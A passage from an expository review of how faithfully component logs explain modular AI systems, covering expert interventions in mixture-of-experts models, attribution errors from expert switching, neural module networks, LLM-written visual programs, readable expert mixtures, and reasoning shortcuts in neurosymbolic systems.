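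For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", zeroing the expert with the highest weight in one layer lowered the probability that the next word would be "brain" from 15.6 to 3.9 percent. Another test involved blocking experts labelled by the words each one favours. Blocking an expert for time words lowered the probability of such words by 34 percent, and blocking one for place names lowered theirs by 23 percent. Blocking an expert for numbers or one for linking words such as "moreover" changed almost nothing, because the router rarely selected those experts on the test prompts.

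Blocking random experts had no effect either, but this is a weak control. A random expert out of 1,024 is very unlikely to be among the four active ones, so blocking it usually changes nothing. Blocking a different active expert would have been a fairer test.

Ternovtsii and Bilak also steered the model by changing the router's input. This router also scores experts by their anchors, so they moved the router's version of each token's vector toward the time expert's anchor. Across 44 prompts, the probability of time words rose by a median of 321 percent. The experts' own input stayed the same, so the effect must come from changes in which experts were selected and how they were weighted. Steering was about as strong with an ordinary router, so the special router made the experts easier to find but did not give them their influence.

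This model is the best case for reading a routing record because each expert always pushes in the same direction. Ternovtsii and Bilak call such experts "monosemantic by construction", but a single direction can raise the scores of many unrelated words at once. When they inspected the words whose scores each of the 8,192 experts raises, they judged only about 15 percent of the experts to be clear specialists and 65 percent to be moderately polysemantic.

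### Forcing experts to run

Li and colleagues partly repaired a damaged run of Qwen1.5-MoE by forcing the router to use a particular expert. They asked the model for facts such as the capital of Canada and scored each answer 1 if the model ranked the correct word first, 1/2 if second, and so on. Switching off one attention head in layer 19 lowered the average score by 29 percent and roughly halved the routing weights of the usual top experts. Forcing the router to use expert 59 in layer 20 then raised the score to 85 percent of its original level.

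Since the damaged model still had 71 percent of its original score, forcing the expert undid about half the damage. Crediting expert 59 in particular would require a comparison with forcing some other expert. The same expert also headed the list of those that seemed important for questions about capitals, yet blocking it in an undamaged run lowered the score only from 0.71 to 0.68. It could help repair the model, but the model hardly needed it. Blocking the top ten experts lowered the score to 0.40. (The paper's abstract also mentions a 76 percent drop for OLMoE, but the figures for capitals show a fall from 1.0 to 0.76, which is 24 percent.)

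Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, forced a whole sequence of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. For colons in computer code, they made the model use the experts it normally uses for colons in clock times, one in each of 32 layers. Digits rose from 9 to 79 percent of the characters the model wrote, compared with 2 percent when they forced random experts. Part of this effect comes from the text itself, since each digit makes another more likely. Forcing the experts for only the first four tokens still raised the share of digits to 60 percent.

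The results were different for topics. In 16 middle layers, the team found the experts the model used most often for Chinese words about religion, then forced the model to use them on neutral English prompts such as "Let me tell you about". English religious words became seven times as likely as with random experts, but their probability was still under 1 percent, and the text the model wrote hardly changed.

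Forcing also gave the chosen experts far more influence than usual. It raised their weight to 0.96, while a naturally top-ranked expert in this model has a weight of about 0.42. When the team set the weight near 0.42, the religion experts still more than tripled the probability of religious words. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Random experts did not raise the probability at any weight, so the choice of expert mattered, but only when its weight was high enough.

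Athmaram and colleagues also removed experts from the same model instead of forcing them. On 64 prompts about religion, they compared removing a religion expert that the model had selected by itself with removing another expert. The probability of religious words fell by 0.26 percentage points more when they removed the religion expert, but the margin of error included zero. Although the forcing results show what these experts can do, the removal results give no good evidence that any single expert was responsible for ordinary text about religion.

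Bandarkar and colleagues used a milder intervention to test their finding that models do better in languages whose middle-layer routing resembles that of English. They identified experts that were active much more often on English maths or medical text than on general text, and raised those experts' router scores while the model answered questions in other languages. Average maths scores rose from 76.4 to 78.0 percent in Qwen3, from 57.5 to 58.9 in Phi-3.5-MoE and from 68.9 to 71.5 in gpt-oss-20b. Medical scores rose by about one point in each model. The changes varied widely by language. In gpt-oss-20b, maths scores rose by 9.6 points in Swahili but fell by 2.8 in Chinese.

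An intervention is less likely to improve scores by accident than to lower them, so these results are good evidence that the selected experts help with the task. But the gains are small, and the team adjusted the number of experts and the strength of the intervention for each model. Suppressing experts never improved the scores, and intervening on slightly different layers lowered them. Some of the gain may therefore come from the search for good settings.

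### Removing whole groups

Removing one expert may do little because similar experts take over. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria therefore blocked groups of 16 experts in Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters (*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, 2026). They used routing counts to choose a group for each of three languages and three skills. Before blocking any experts, they decided that a group would count as a specialized unit if blocking it hurt its own language or skill more than blocking 16 random experts did, and hurt every other language or skill at most a third as much.

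Only the Arabic group passed once the team allowed for the margin of error. Blocking it raised the loss by 1.80 on Arabic text and by 0.43 on English. The top of the range for blocking random groups was 0.64 on Arabic text. Blocking four of the other five groups also damaged the group's own language or skill more than blocking random experts did, but it did too much damage elsewhere.

The result also depended on the measure. Blocking the code group greatly raised the model's loss on the text of programming problems but did not change how many of 60 problems it solved. This suggests that an expert can affect how well a model predicts text without affecting whether it gets a task right, though 60 problems are too few to rule out a modest drop in the share solved.

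The test may have been too hard to pass. The paper seems to define a group as 16 expert numbers and to block those numbers in every layer, since it lists experts 30 and 86 in both the Spanish and Arabic groups without mentioning a layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no built-in connection with expert 30 in the next. Grouping experts by number would therefore mix unrelated ones and make clean groups harder to find.

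### Why the results differ

| Study | Parameters in the model | Experts changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternovtsii and Bilak | 0.08 billion | One very simple expert | From no effect to a 75 percent drop for one word |
| Engmann and colleagues | 7 to 16 billion | One to seven in one layer | Small effect at most positions, large at a few |
| Athmaram and colleagues | 30 billion | One forced in each of 16 or 32 layers | Large effect on format, small on topic |
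| Athmaram and colleagues | 30 billion | One removed in one layer | No reliable effect on topic |
| Salomone and colleagues | 218 billion | 16 blocked throughout the model | Large effect, rarely confined to one subject |

The extent of the intervention seems to matter more than the size of the model. Removing one expert in one layer usually has little effect, but removing many experts throughout the network usually has a large one. Model size does not explain the pattern, since the smallest and largest models both show large effects, and the 30-billion-parameter model shows a large effect or none depending on the intervention.

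Routing design probably matters too, though nobody has isolated its effect. Athmaram and colleagues repeated the religion test on three more models. Relative to random experts, forcing multiplied the probability of religious words by 3.2 in Qwen1.5-MoE, 1.3 in OLMoE and 0.2 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They suspect that the shared experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite leave no single routed expert with much influence over a topic. But Qwen1.5-MoE also has a shared expert. Models also differ in whether they rescale the selected experts' weights, so the same boost to a score can change the experts' total influence in one model but not in another. In OLMoE, forcing the clock-time experts had no effect at first, but it raised the share of digits to 28 percent when the team kept that total fixed.

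The choice of cases explains much of the apparent conflict over single experts. The fall in the probability of "brain" corresponds to a rise in loss of about 1.4. Removing seven experts raised the loss by more than that at the worst 5 percent of positions in OLMoE's last layer, but hardly changed it at the median position. A researcher who picked a striking example from those positions would therefore report a much larger effect than one who reported the median.

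Routing counts are more informative about which experts a kind of task relies on than about which expert produced a particular answer. They barely helped Engmann and colleagues identify which of the few experts active at one token mattered most. They did help Bandarkar and colleagues and Salomone and colleagues, who looked for experts used more for one subject than for other text and intervened on many of them over many questions.

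### Later layers choose again

Replacing an expert changes the token's vector, which every later router takes as input. Suppose a later router keeps the eight highest scores, and the eighth and ninth are 1.00 and 0.98. If the replacement raises the ninth score by 0.01, the same experts run, but if the increase is 0.03, the ninth expert replaces the eighth and the output can change abruptly. The effect of the original replacement then includes the effect of this switch, which depends on how close the later scores are.

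Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how often replacing active experts changes which experts later layers select. They replaced active experts in up to three layers of Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 at the last token of multiple-choice questions. They also recorded how much the gap between the scores of the correct answer and its strongest competitor changed. When they replaced two or three experts together, at least one later layer selected different experts in 91.5 percent of cases in Qwen3.6 and 83.5 percent in Gemma 4.

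They then repeated the replacements while making the later layers keep their original experts. The effects were about 92 percent as large on average, but the effect of an individual replacement often changed considerably. In Qwen3.6, the average effect was 0.108 and the average difference between the two versions was 0.058, more than half as large. In Gemma 4, the figures were 0.401 and 0.123. So even for one prompt, the measured effect of an expert depends on whether later layers can switch experts.

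The combined effect of several replacements isn't the sum of their separate effects either. Xu and colleagues measured each replacement by itself and used the sum to predict the effect of combining them. In Qwen3.6, the prediction was wrong by 0.048 on average, nearly half the size of a typical effect. An overseer who tested experts one at a time could not reliably work out what a group of them had done.

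Xu and colleagues developed a method that predicts the later switches and cuts the error of an existing technique by 22 to 63 percent. For now, it is slower than making the replacement and looking at the result. Running all 32 combinations for one question took about two seconds, while the method needed over a minute of preparation, so anyone with access to the model is better off running the experiment. The study covers only two models, three layers in each, and the score of a single next token, so the switches might matter more or less over a long answer.

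### Scores that fail to add up

Switches between experts also cause trouble for methods that divide the credit for an output among the words of the input. One of the best known is *integrated gradients*. It starts from a blank input, such as one in which every word's vector is all zeros, and moves toward the real input in small steps. At each step it measures the slope, meaning how fast the output would change if one part of the input changed slightly. A part's score is its average slope along the way multiplied by how far that part moved:

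Aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope of f with respect to xᵢ

Here x is the real input, b the blank one and f the output to be explained. For a smooth function, the scores add up to the change in the output, f(x) − f(b), as adding up the slopes along a path gives the height climbed. This property, called completeness, is much of the method's appeal.

The method fails if the output jumps anywhere along the path. Suppose that as the input goes from 0 to 1, the output rises with a slope of 1 but also jumps by 1 at the halfway point. The output rises by 2 in total, but the method assigns only 1, because the jump has no slope to measure. Taking smaller steps doesn't help. In an MoE model, a switch from one expert to another can create such a jump.

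*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested the method on OLMoE with 60 questions. When the router chose experts afresh at every step, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the true change was 56 percent of that change with 20 steps, 121 percent with 50 and 47 percent with 200. When the router had to keep the experts it had selected for the real input, the gap fell smoothly from 37 percent with 50 steps to 17 percent with 200. Switching experts therefore accounts for much of the error but not necessarily all of it.

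Even when the scores don't add up, they can still rank words usefully, though nobody should read a score as a word's exact share of the credit. For 91 percent of the tokens tested, Nguyen found that removing words in order of their scores affected the output more than removing them in random order. Keeping the experts fixed makes the shares more consistent, but they then describe a model that would have used the same experts whatever the input.

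## Tests of modules designed to do a named job

A designed module, unlike an expert in an MoE model, has a named job from the start, so people can specify what it should return for a given input and check whether it does.

The network that judged the statement about black dogs is a *neural module network*. In this kind of network, a parser turns a sentence into a program, and an executor runs the program on a picture or a text. For "All the dogs are black", the program is

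equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

An object detector first proposes boxes around things in the picture. The "find" and "filter" modules then give each box a probability of belonging in their output. For a picture of two dogs, only one of them black, the modules should return the following:

| Step | Correct output |
|---|---|
| find[dogs] | Both dogs |
| filter[black](find[dogs]) | The black dog |
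| First count | 2 |
| Second count | 1 |
| equal | False |

In the trained network, "find" left out one dog, yet the network correctly answered "false". If the missing dog was the one that wasn't black, and the later modules had done their named jobs, both counts would have been 1 and the answer would have been "true". So at least one later module was probably not doing its named job either.

The "count" module is the most likely cause. In the most flexible version of the network, it received a summary of what the boxes looked like as well as their probabilities, so it could partly determine what to count without relying on "find". Subramanian and colleagues show an example in which "find" gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but "count" still returned the correct number, three.

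Training on final answers allows this because it rewards any set of intermediate outputs that leads to the right answer. Take the statement "There are two black dogs". If "find" returns only the black dogs and "filter" passes them on unchanged, the count is the same as if each module had done its own job. No number of such examples would give the network a reason to separate the two steps. (Researchers who study neurosymbolic systems call a similar failure a reasoning shortcut.)

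### Checking each module's output

Earlier researchers had mostly looked at a few examples or asked people how clear the steps seemed. Subramanian and colleagues instead had experts draw the correct boxes for every module on 536 picture examples, and collected the correct passages for 215 questions about texts. They also supplied the correct programs, so a bad score could not come from parser errors.

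For pictures, a module got credit for a box if it gave the box a probability above 0.5 and the box overlapped enough with one the annotator drew. The faithfulness score is the F1 of these matches, averaged over examples. Even perfect modules would score only 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposes no suitable box.

| Version of the network | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without modules | 71.7 | – |
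| Flexible "count" | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| "Count" adds up the probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| "Count" with under 300 parameters | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| The same, with context removed | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| The same, with "find" and "filter" pretrained | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| The same, with both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The flexible version was almost as accurate as the ordinary network, but its modules seldom did their named jobs. Its precision and recall both averaged 0.39, but its F1 was only 0.11, so the two were rarely high on the same example.

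### Repairing the modules

The first repair was to make "count" less capable. A module that only adds up probabilities has no access to the picture, so when "find" is wrong the count is wrong too, and training corrects "find". But addition counts an object twice if two boxes overlap, and it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5 percent each as one object. The version with under 300 parameters learns to discount such boxes without access to their contents.

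In another repair, the researchers trained "find" and "filter" in advance on questions such as "Are there any red cars?", using pictures with labeled boxes. They also removed context from the words, because a language model's vector for "car" in "red car" may already contain "red", which lets "find" look for red cars and leaves "filter" with nothing to do. In one example, "find" had to locate llamas but selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because it had picked up the word "eating" from the sentence and none of them was eating. After the researchers blanked out the other words, "find" located the llamas.

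With all three repairs, average faithfulness reached 0.47, just over half of what was attainable, and accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower than the flexible version's. Faithfulness varied widely between words. "Find" scored 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the dataset, but 0.05 for safety pins. An overseer who sees "find" in a log needs to know which object the module was meant to find before trusting that it did what its name says. Part of the shortfall comes from the test itself, because annotators struggle to draw a box around water or grass.

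For texts, the team measured how little probability each module gave to the correct passages, so a lower score is better. Training on intermediate outputs lowered the score from 11.2 to 6.5 without making the answers worse. When the team removed the modules for sorting and comparing, the score rose to 8.4. Without a module to pick the longest touchdown from a list, "find" had to pick it directly instead of returning all the touchdowns. So what a module does can depend on which other modules the designer has provided.

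The team's results leave open whether faithful modules cope better with new kinds of question. On pictures, the team tested three versions on longer programs and new combinations of modules, and the least faithful version tended to do best. On texts, they trained the network on questions about maximums and tested it on questions about minimums. Supervising the modules raised the F1 of its answers from 32.3 to 78.3, but the supervised network had also received extra information about numbers and dates, which might have helped it whether or not its modules became more faithful.

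The annotations also can't show whether later modules use a correct output. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests this in language models that fill in a rubric or checklist before giving a verdict. In each task, a fixed rule, such as adding up the item scores, determines the verdict. The researchers edit the rubric and check whether the model's verdict changes as the rule requires. A similar edit to the output of "find" would always change the result of a "count" module that only adds up probabilities, but might not change the result of one that can look at the boxes.

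### Programs written by language models

In newer systems, a language model writes the program. *Visual Programming* (2022) introduced VisProg, which answers a question about a picture by writing a short script that calls existing vision models. VisProg uses these models as they are, without training them together on final answers, so training cannot shift one model's work to another, as it did with "find" and "filter". *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), a survey of such systems, makes the strong claim that "the generated program itself becomes the explanation of the reasoning process".

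Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, had two experienced programmers grade 100 programs that had given the right answer. The programmers judged 77 percent to be fully correct and 14 percent to be incorrect, including 4 percent that had nothing to do with the question. The supplement to the published version, *ViUniT* (2025), shows that the "fully correct" group includes programs with an average grade of "partially correct". This leniency may explain why the abstract puts incorrect programs at 33 percent. The graders often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.59 when the grades were merged into two categories.

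The supplement includes three programs for the question "Are there any plastic tables in the picture?" The team tested each program on five generated pictures, three of which were supposed to contain a plastic table.

- One program searched for "plastic" and for "table" and answered yes if it found either. It said yes to all five pictures. On a photograph that does contain a plastic table, it would be right for the wrong reason.
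- Another searched for "plastic table". This code reads as a correct account of the task, but it also said yes to all five pictures, apparently because the detector accepted tables of any material. Here the module ignored an adjective it should have used, whereas the "find" that looked for llamas used a word it should have ignored.
- The third found the tables and then checked whether they were plastic. It got all five pictures right. A reader would assume that it examined each table in turn, but the code examines the whole picture once for every table it finds. The slip makes no difference on these five pictures, but it could if a later question asked which of the tables was plastic.

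A reader can expose the first program just by reading the code. Exposing the second requires testing the detector, and exposing the third requires unusually careful reading.

Panagopoulou and colleagues use such tests to choose among programs. A language model writes picture descriptions and the expected answers, an image generator draws the pictures, and the system keeps whichever of five candidate programs passes the most tests. Among programs that gave the right answer, the share judged fully correct rose to 86 percent and the share judged incorrect fell to 5 percent. This is a worthwhile gain, especially since only about 75 percent of the tests were correct, but some right answers still came from incorrect programs.

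A log of a visual program can also include what each step returned, which makes it much more useful when an answer is wrong. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) describes a case in which VisProg had to say whether a picture contained a laptop or a chair made of plastic. The program found both objects, cropped them and asked a question-answering model whether each was plastic. For the laptop, the model gave "no" a score of 0.69 and "yes" 0.30. That answer was wrong, and it made the final answer wrong too. Anyone reading the log can quickly find the faulty step, but they can't tell why the model judged that the laptop wasn't plastic, because the model is a neural network with no readable steps of its own.

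Researchers have used such logs to find where errors usually arise, and their results differ. In the original VisProg study, wrong programs were the leading cause of error on one set of questions about photographs, affecting 16 percent of the samples. *VDebugger* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) attributed 58 percent of errors to program logic. The 2025 study checked 100 examples from each of three datasets and found that most errors came from the vision models and very few from the programs. These studies used different systems and data, so they don't establish a trend, but newer language models could plausibly write better programs. If so, a larger share of the remaining errors would arise inside the modules, where the program can't explain them.

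Some systems now let the language model write arbitrary code instead of choosing from a fixed list of operations. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that work with code and images, notes that this allows more kinds of visual operation but makes it harder to check that the steps are relevant and faithful.

### Experts with assigned roles

Designers can also name the experts in an MoE model. In *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) studied a design for inputs that combine several *modalities*, or kinds of data, such as text and images. Each modality has a "uniqueness" expert, which handles information found only in that modality. A "redundancy" expert handles information the modalities share, and a "synergy" expert handles information that emerges only when they are combined. The model runs every expert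 and adds up their outputs using routing weights.

Training enforces the roles by replacing one modality with random noise. If noise replaces the image, the text expert's output should stay the same and the image expert's should change. The redundancy expert's output should stay stable when any one modality is replaced, while the synergy expert's should change.

Kim and colleagues suspected that such experts might still process their inputs in nearly the same way, since they share the same encoders and train on the same task. They therefore added a penalty on overlap between the experts' internal vectors:

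total loss = task loss + α × role loss + λ × overlap

Here α and λ set the strength of the two added terms. The team tried three measures of overlap. The first is the squared cosine similarity between two experts' vectors for the same example. The second, CKA, compares the experts over a whole batch and is high if they treat the same examples as alike. The third, adapted from the Barlow Twins method, penalizes correlations between different coordinates of two experts' vectors.

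To measure faithfulness, the researchers used a standard method to rank the features of each input, such as words or parts of an image, by their apparent importance to the prediction. They then replaced features with average values and calculated two quantities:

comprehensiveness = score with all features − score without the top features

sufficiency = score with all features − score with only the top features

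Suppose a model gives its prediction a score of 0.90. If the score falls to 0.50 without the top features, comprehensiveness is 0.40, which suggests the prediction depended on them. If the score is 0.80 with only the top features, sufficiency is 0.10, which suggests they were nearly enough. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. As a control, Kim and colleagues also measured both quantities for randomly chosen features and reported the gap, where larger is better. They averaged over the top 5 to 25 percent of features.

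| Dataset | Comprehensiveness gap, roles only | With an overlap penalty | Sufficiency gap, roles only | With an overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App screens | 13.2 | 22.4 to 29.1 | 8.8 | 16.2 to 23.0 |
| Hospital records | 3.3 | 5.3 to 8.8 | 3.8 | 4.7 to 8.4 |
| Films | 20.4 | 24.7 to 27.1 | 23.9 | 26.1 to 26.5 |

All three penalties improved both measures on all three datasets, and average accuracy changed little. The size of the gain is uncertain because each figure averages only three training runs, and the best result for app screens, 29.1, has a standard deviation of 11.4. The researchers also chose λ from 18 values, partly by looking for the largest comprehensiveness gap on validation data, while the version without a penalty had only one setting. They reported results on separate test data but used the same trained models, so a lucky training run could have improved the results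 on both sets.

Roles alone did not help. On app screens, adding roles to a version with neither roles nor a penalty lowered the comprehensiveness gap from 16.5 to 13.2 and the sufficiency gap from 13.5 to 8.8. The penalty alone made little difference to comprehensiveness and lowered sufficiency, so most of the gain came from using the two together.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure whether the ranking picked out the right input features, but not whether the synergy expert handles synergy. To test this, Kim and colleagues used artificial data with two modalities and a known structure. In the synergy data, for example, the label could depend on whether exactly one of two signals was on, so neither signal was useful without the other. They measured how much routing weight went to the expert whose role matched the data.

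With four experts, an equal share would be 25 percent. On the synergy data, the synergy expert received 16 percent before the penalty and 27 percent after it. Across all four settings, the matching expert received 16 to 31 percent before and 27 to 42 percent after. So even with the penalty, most of the weight went to experts other than the one the data was built to suit. Someone who saw 27 percent for the synergy expert in a routing record could not conclude that synergy accounted for 27 percent of the decision.

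### Experts that people can read

The strong claim does best when each expert is simple enough for a person to read. Ismail, Arik and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Mixture of Experts*, proposed such a design for tables and time series. Each expert is a simple model, such as a linear formula or a small decision tree, and a gate assigns each case to exactly one of them. If the gate is also a simple model, the whole system amounts to a short list of rules. A made-up system for predicting a shop's sales might be:

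- If 2 × temperature − rainfall is above 10, sales = 50 + 3 × temperature.
- Otherwise, sales = 80 − rainfall.

On a day with a temperature of 12 and rainfall of 4, the gate's value is 20, so the first formula applies and predicts sales of 86. This record answers all four questions about a component: which expert acted, what it calculated, why the gate selected it, and what the other expert would have predicted (76). Ismail and colleagues call such explanations exact descriptions of how the system computes its prediction, which is correct for this version of the design.

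In another version, the gate is a neural network. Readers can still see the formula behind each prediction, but not why the gate chose it. For time series, the gate also receives the experts' recent errors, so it may favour an expert because that expert has been accurate lately. That reason is understandable, but it explains nothing about the case itself.

Chatterjee, Dey and Bose (2026), in *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*, combined three kinds of expert with a linear gate. Shallow decision trees apply two or three yes-or-no tests in a row, linear support vector machines separate classes with a straight boundary, and quadratic discriminants can separate them with a curved one.

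In each round of training, the algorithm first calculates each expert's share of responsibility for each example. It multiplies the expert's gate weight by the probability the expert assigned to the correct class, then divides by the total for all experts. If two experts have equal gate weights and assigned the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The algorithm then refits each expert, giving more weight to examples where the expert's share is larger, and moves the gate's weights toward the shares.

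The prediction mixes the outputs of all the experts, however, and this makes the record less exact than in the shop example. Chatterjee and colleagues count a case as belonging to the expert with the largest gate weight, which need not agree with the final answer:

| Expert | Gate weight | Probability of class 1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.220 |
| Support vector machine | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.035 |
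| Quadratic discriminant | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 |

The contributions add up to 0.305, so the system predicts class 2. The usage statistics would count this case under the tree, which favoured class 1. A reader can see what happened from all the numbers but would be misled by the name of the leading expert alone.

Knowing that the quadratic expert was active also doesn't show that the true boundary was curved. In one artificial dataset, the true boundary consists of two straight lines that meet at a kink. The gate assigned one line mainly to the support vector machine and the other to the quadratic discriminant, which can draw straight boundaries as well as curved ones.

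### The price of readability

Chatterjee and colleagues compared their mixture with a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read. When the mixture used the better of two tree depths, the forest was more accurate on four of eight real datasets, the mixture was more accurate on three, and they tied on one. The forest's largest leads were on sonar signals (0.80 against 0.73) and wine chemistry (0.99 against 0.94). The mixture's largest lead was in predicting income from census data (0.85 against 0.79), but a mixture made only of trees also reached 0.85 there.

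When one expert handled more than 90 percent of a dataset's cases, the team also trained that expert alone and reported the higher score. The support vector machine handled 90.2 percent of the census cases, and the trees handled every case in a control task called Gym. The reported accuracy on these two datasets may therefore come from a single model, with no gating decision to explain.

Simple experts can also be too large to read. Each sonar signal has 60 measurements, so the quadratic expert, which led in 67 percent of the sonar cases, describes each class by 60 averages and 1,830 variances and covariances. That makes 3,780 numbers for two classes, estimated from 156 training examples. Nobody could see from these numbers why a particular echo was classified as a mine and not a rock, even though a statistician knows what each number means. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that they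 did not fully assess whether their explanations are useful, faithful or stable.

Like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, even a short formula doesn't explain why it includes the terms it does. The shop's rule doesn't show whether warm weather brings in customers or merely coincides with the school holidays. A manager would want to know that before trusting the rule in an unusually warm January.

Readable experts also need readable inputs. A person can interpret temperature or rainfall, but usually not a single pixel or one coordinate of a token's vector, so a reader would learn very little from a linear formula over thousands of pixels or coordinates, even though the formula would be exact. The approach therefore suits tables and time series much better than language or pictures.

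Ismail and colleagues report accuracy comparable to neural networks across 15 datasets of tables and time series. For harder problems, they offer a version in which a first gate, itself a neural network, sends each case to either a readable expert or an ordinary neural network. On a retail forecasting task, the gate could send about 40 percent of cases to readable experts without losing accuracy. The other 60 percent were mostly cases that simple models predict badly. For those, Ismail and colleagues suggest explanation methods applied after the fact, which they expect to be less faithful. An overseer would then have exact formulas mainly for the easier cases.

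## Proofs and tests on hybrid neurosymbolic systems

Neurosymbolic systems can apply readable rules to pictures because the rules work on symbols, such as "pedestrian" and "red light", instead of pixels. Researchers call these symbols *concepts*. A neural network called the *concept extractor* supplies the concepts, and the *inference layer* applies the rules to them to produce an answer, called the *label*.

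*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, uses a self-driving car as its example. The extractor reports whether a camera picture contains a pedestrian and whether it contains a red light. The system's one rule is that the car stops if there is either and otherwise goes. Extractors usually output probabilities, and DeepProbLog, one of the best-known systems, calculates each label's probability by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of concepts that lead to it. If the extractor gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2, and treats the two as independent, the probability of neither is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92.

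This looks like the best case for treating a record of components as an explanation. The log would list "red light", the rule and "stop". Anyone can check the rule against traffic law and work out that the car would have kept going if the extractor had reported nothing. MYCIN's rule traces could be checked in the same way, but a doctor typed in the facts about the patient. Here a network supplies the facts, usually without having been trained on labeled examples of the symbols. Labeling every concept in every picture is expensive, so engineers generally train the whole system on pictures and correct actions alone.

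Some neurosymbolic systems don't run their rules when they answer. The Semantic Loss method uses the rules only in training, to penalize a network whose concepts and labels contradict each other. The trained network outputs the label directly, so the rules describe its training and are at best a guess about how it reached a particular answer.

### Twenty-seven mappings, one of them intended

A picture can show neither a pedestrian nor a red light, only a red light, only a pedestrian, or both. Suppose all four situations occur in training and the extractor can learn any mapping from situations to combinations of symbols. "Neither" must map to itself, because no other combination makes the car go. Each of the other three situations must map to one of the three combinations that make the car stop. So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings always give the right action.

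The designers intended only one of the 27 mappings. The other 26 are *reasoning shortcuts*, in which the system gives correct answers even though its symbols don't stand for the concepts they are named after. The table shows one shortcut, in which the system reports a red light whenever the car should stop.

| In the picture | Combinations that give the right action | Reported by this shortcut | Action | Action in an emergency |
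|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Go | Go |
| Red light | Red light, pedestrian or both | Red light | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light, pedestrian or both | Red light | Stop | Go (wrong) |
| Both | Red light, pedestrian or both | Red light | Stop | Go (wrong) |

This car stops for a pedestrian and reports a red light. No test of its driving under the original rule would reveal the error, and more pictures of the same kind wouldn't remove it. The log is accurate about the rule that the inference layer applied, but the reason it gives is false. (The "find" module that took over the job of "filter" went wrong in much the same way.)

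The last column shows what happens when engineers reuse the extractor in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. The hidden error now sends the ambulance toward people in the road. Of the 27 mappings, 15 would make the ambulance drive on in at least one situation with a pedestrian, eight would only make it stop needlessly at red lights, and four would always lead to the correct action.

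A formal proof does not protect against this. Engineers could prove that the ambulance never moves while the symbol "pedestrian" is on. The proof would be valid, but the ambulance could still hit a pedestrian whom the extractor had reported as a red light. However, Marconato and colleagues stress that shortcuts do no harm when the only goal is correct labels under the original rules.

### When labels determine the concepts

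Write f for the extractor, f\* for an extractor with the intended meanings, and β for the inference layer. Training on labels can at most establish that

β(f(x)) = β(f\*(x)) for every training picture x.

If β gives two combinations of concepts the same label, f can differ from f\* and still pass, however many pictures there are. Statisticians would call the extractor *non-identifiable*, meaning that the data cannot determine which extractor the system has learned.

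Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, turned this observation into a count. Let g be the true combination of concepts in a picture and α a mapping from true combinations to reported ones. The number of mappings that fit the labels is

Σ 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data},

where the sum runs over every α the extractor can learn, and 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The intended mapping always fits, so the number of shortcuts is this total minus one. The proof assumes that each picture determines its concepts and that each combination of concepts determines one label.

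According to the formula, shortcuts have four causes, which are the rules, the training data, the range of mappings the network can learn, and the training objective, or loss. If the rules required a different action in each of the four situations, only the intended mapping would fit. If no training picture showed a pedestrian and a red light together, that situation could map to any of the four combinations, and the count would rise from 27 to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. Some of the extra mappings would make the car drive on when it met both. The loss can penalize a mapping even though its labels are right.

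In arithmetic, a few extra training examples can rule out wrong readings of the digits. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits one at a time, and its only training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be correct. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading of all four digits. The first new sum determines the 5. Given the 5, 4 + 5 = 9 determines the 4 and 5 + 3 = 8 determines the 3, and then 3 + 2 = 5 determines the 2.

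Marconato and colleagues also give conditions under which perfect label predictions guarantee correct concepts. Besides the two assumptions behind the count, the intended mapping must be the only one that fits, and hedging between concept combinations that lead to different labels must give no advantage. DeepProbLog meets the last condition. In practice, though, training doesn't produce perfect predictions, and for sums of two digits the known bound on concept error shrinks only with the square root of the label error. Ignoring a constant factor, the bound allows one misread digit in 100 when one sum in 10,000 is wrong.

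A designer can check for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes a program that searches for a second mapping from outputs to meanings that satisfies the rules. In one example, four outputs of a network should stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and last to add up to 3, and the middle two as well. Even if each number has to appear exactly once, eight mappings fit. Specifying that the second output means 1 leaves two mappings, and also specifying that the first means 0 leaves only the intended one.

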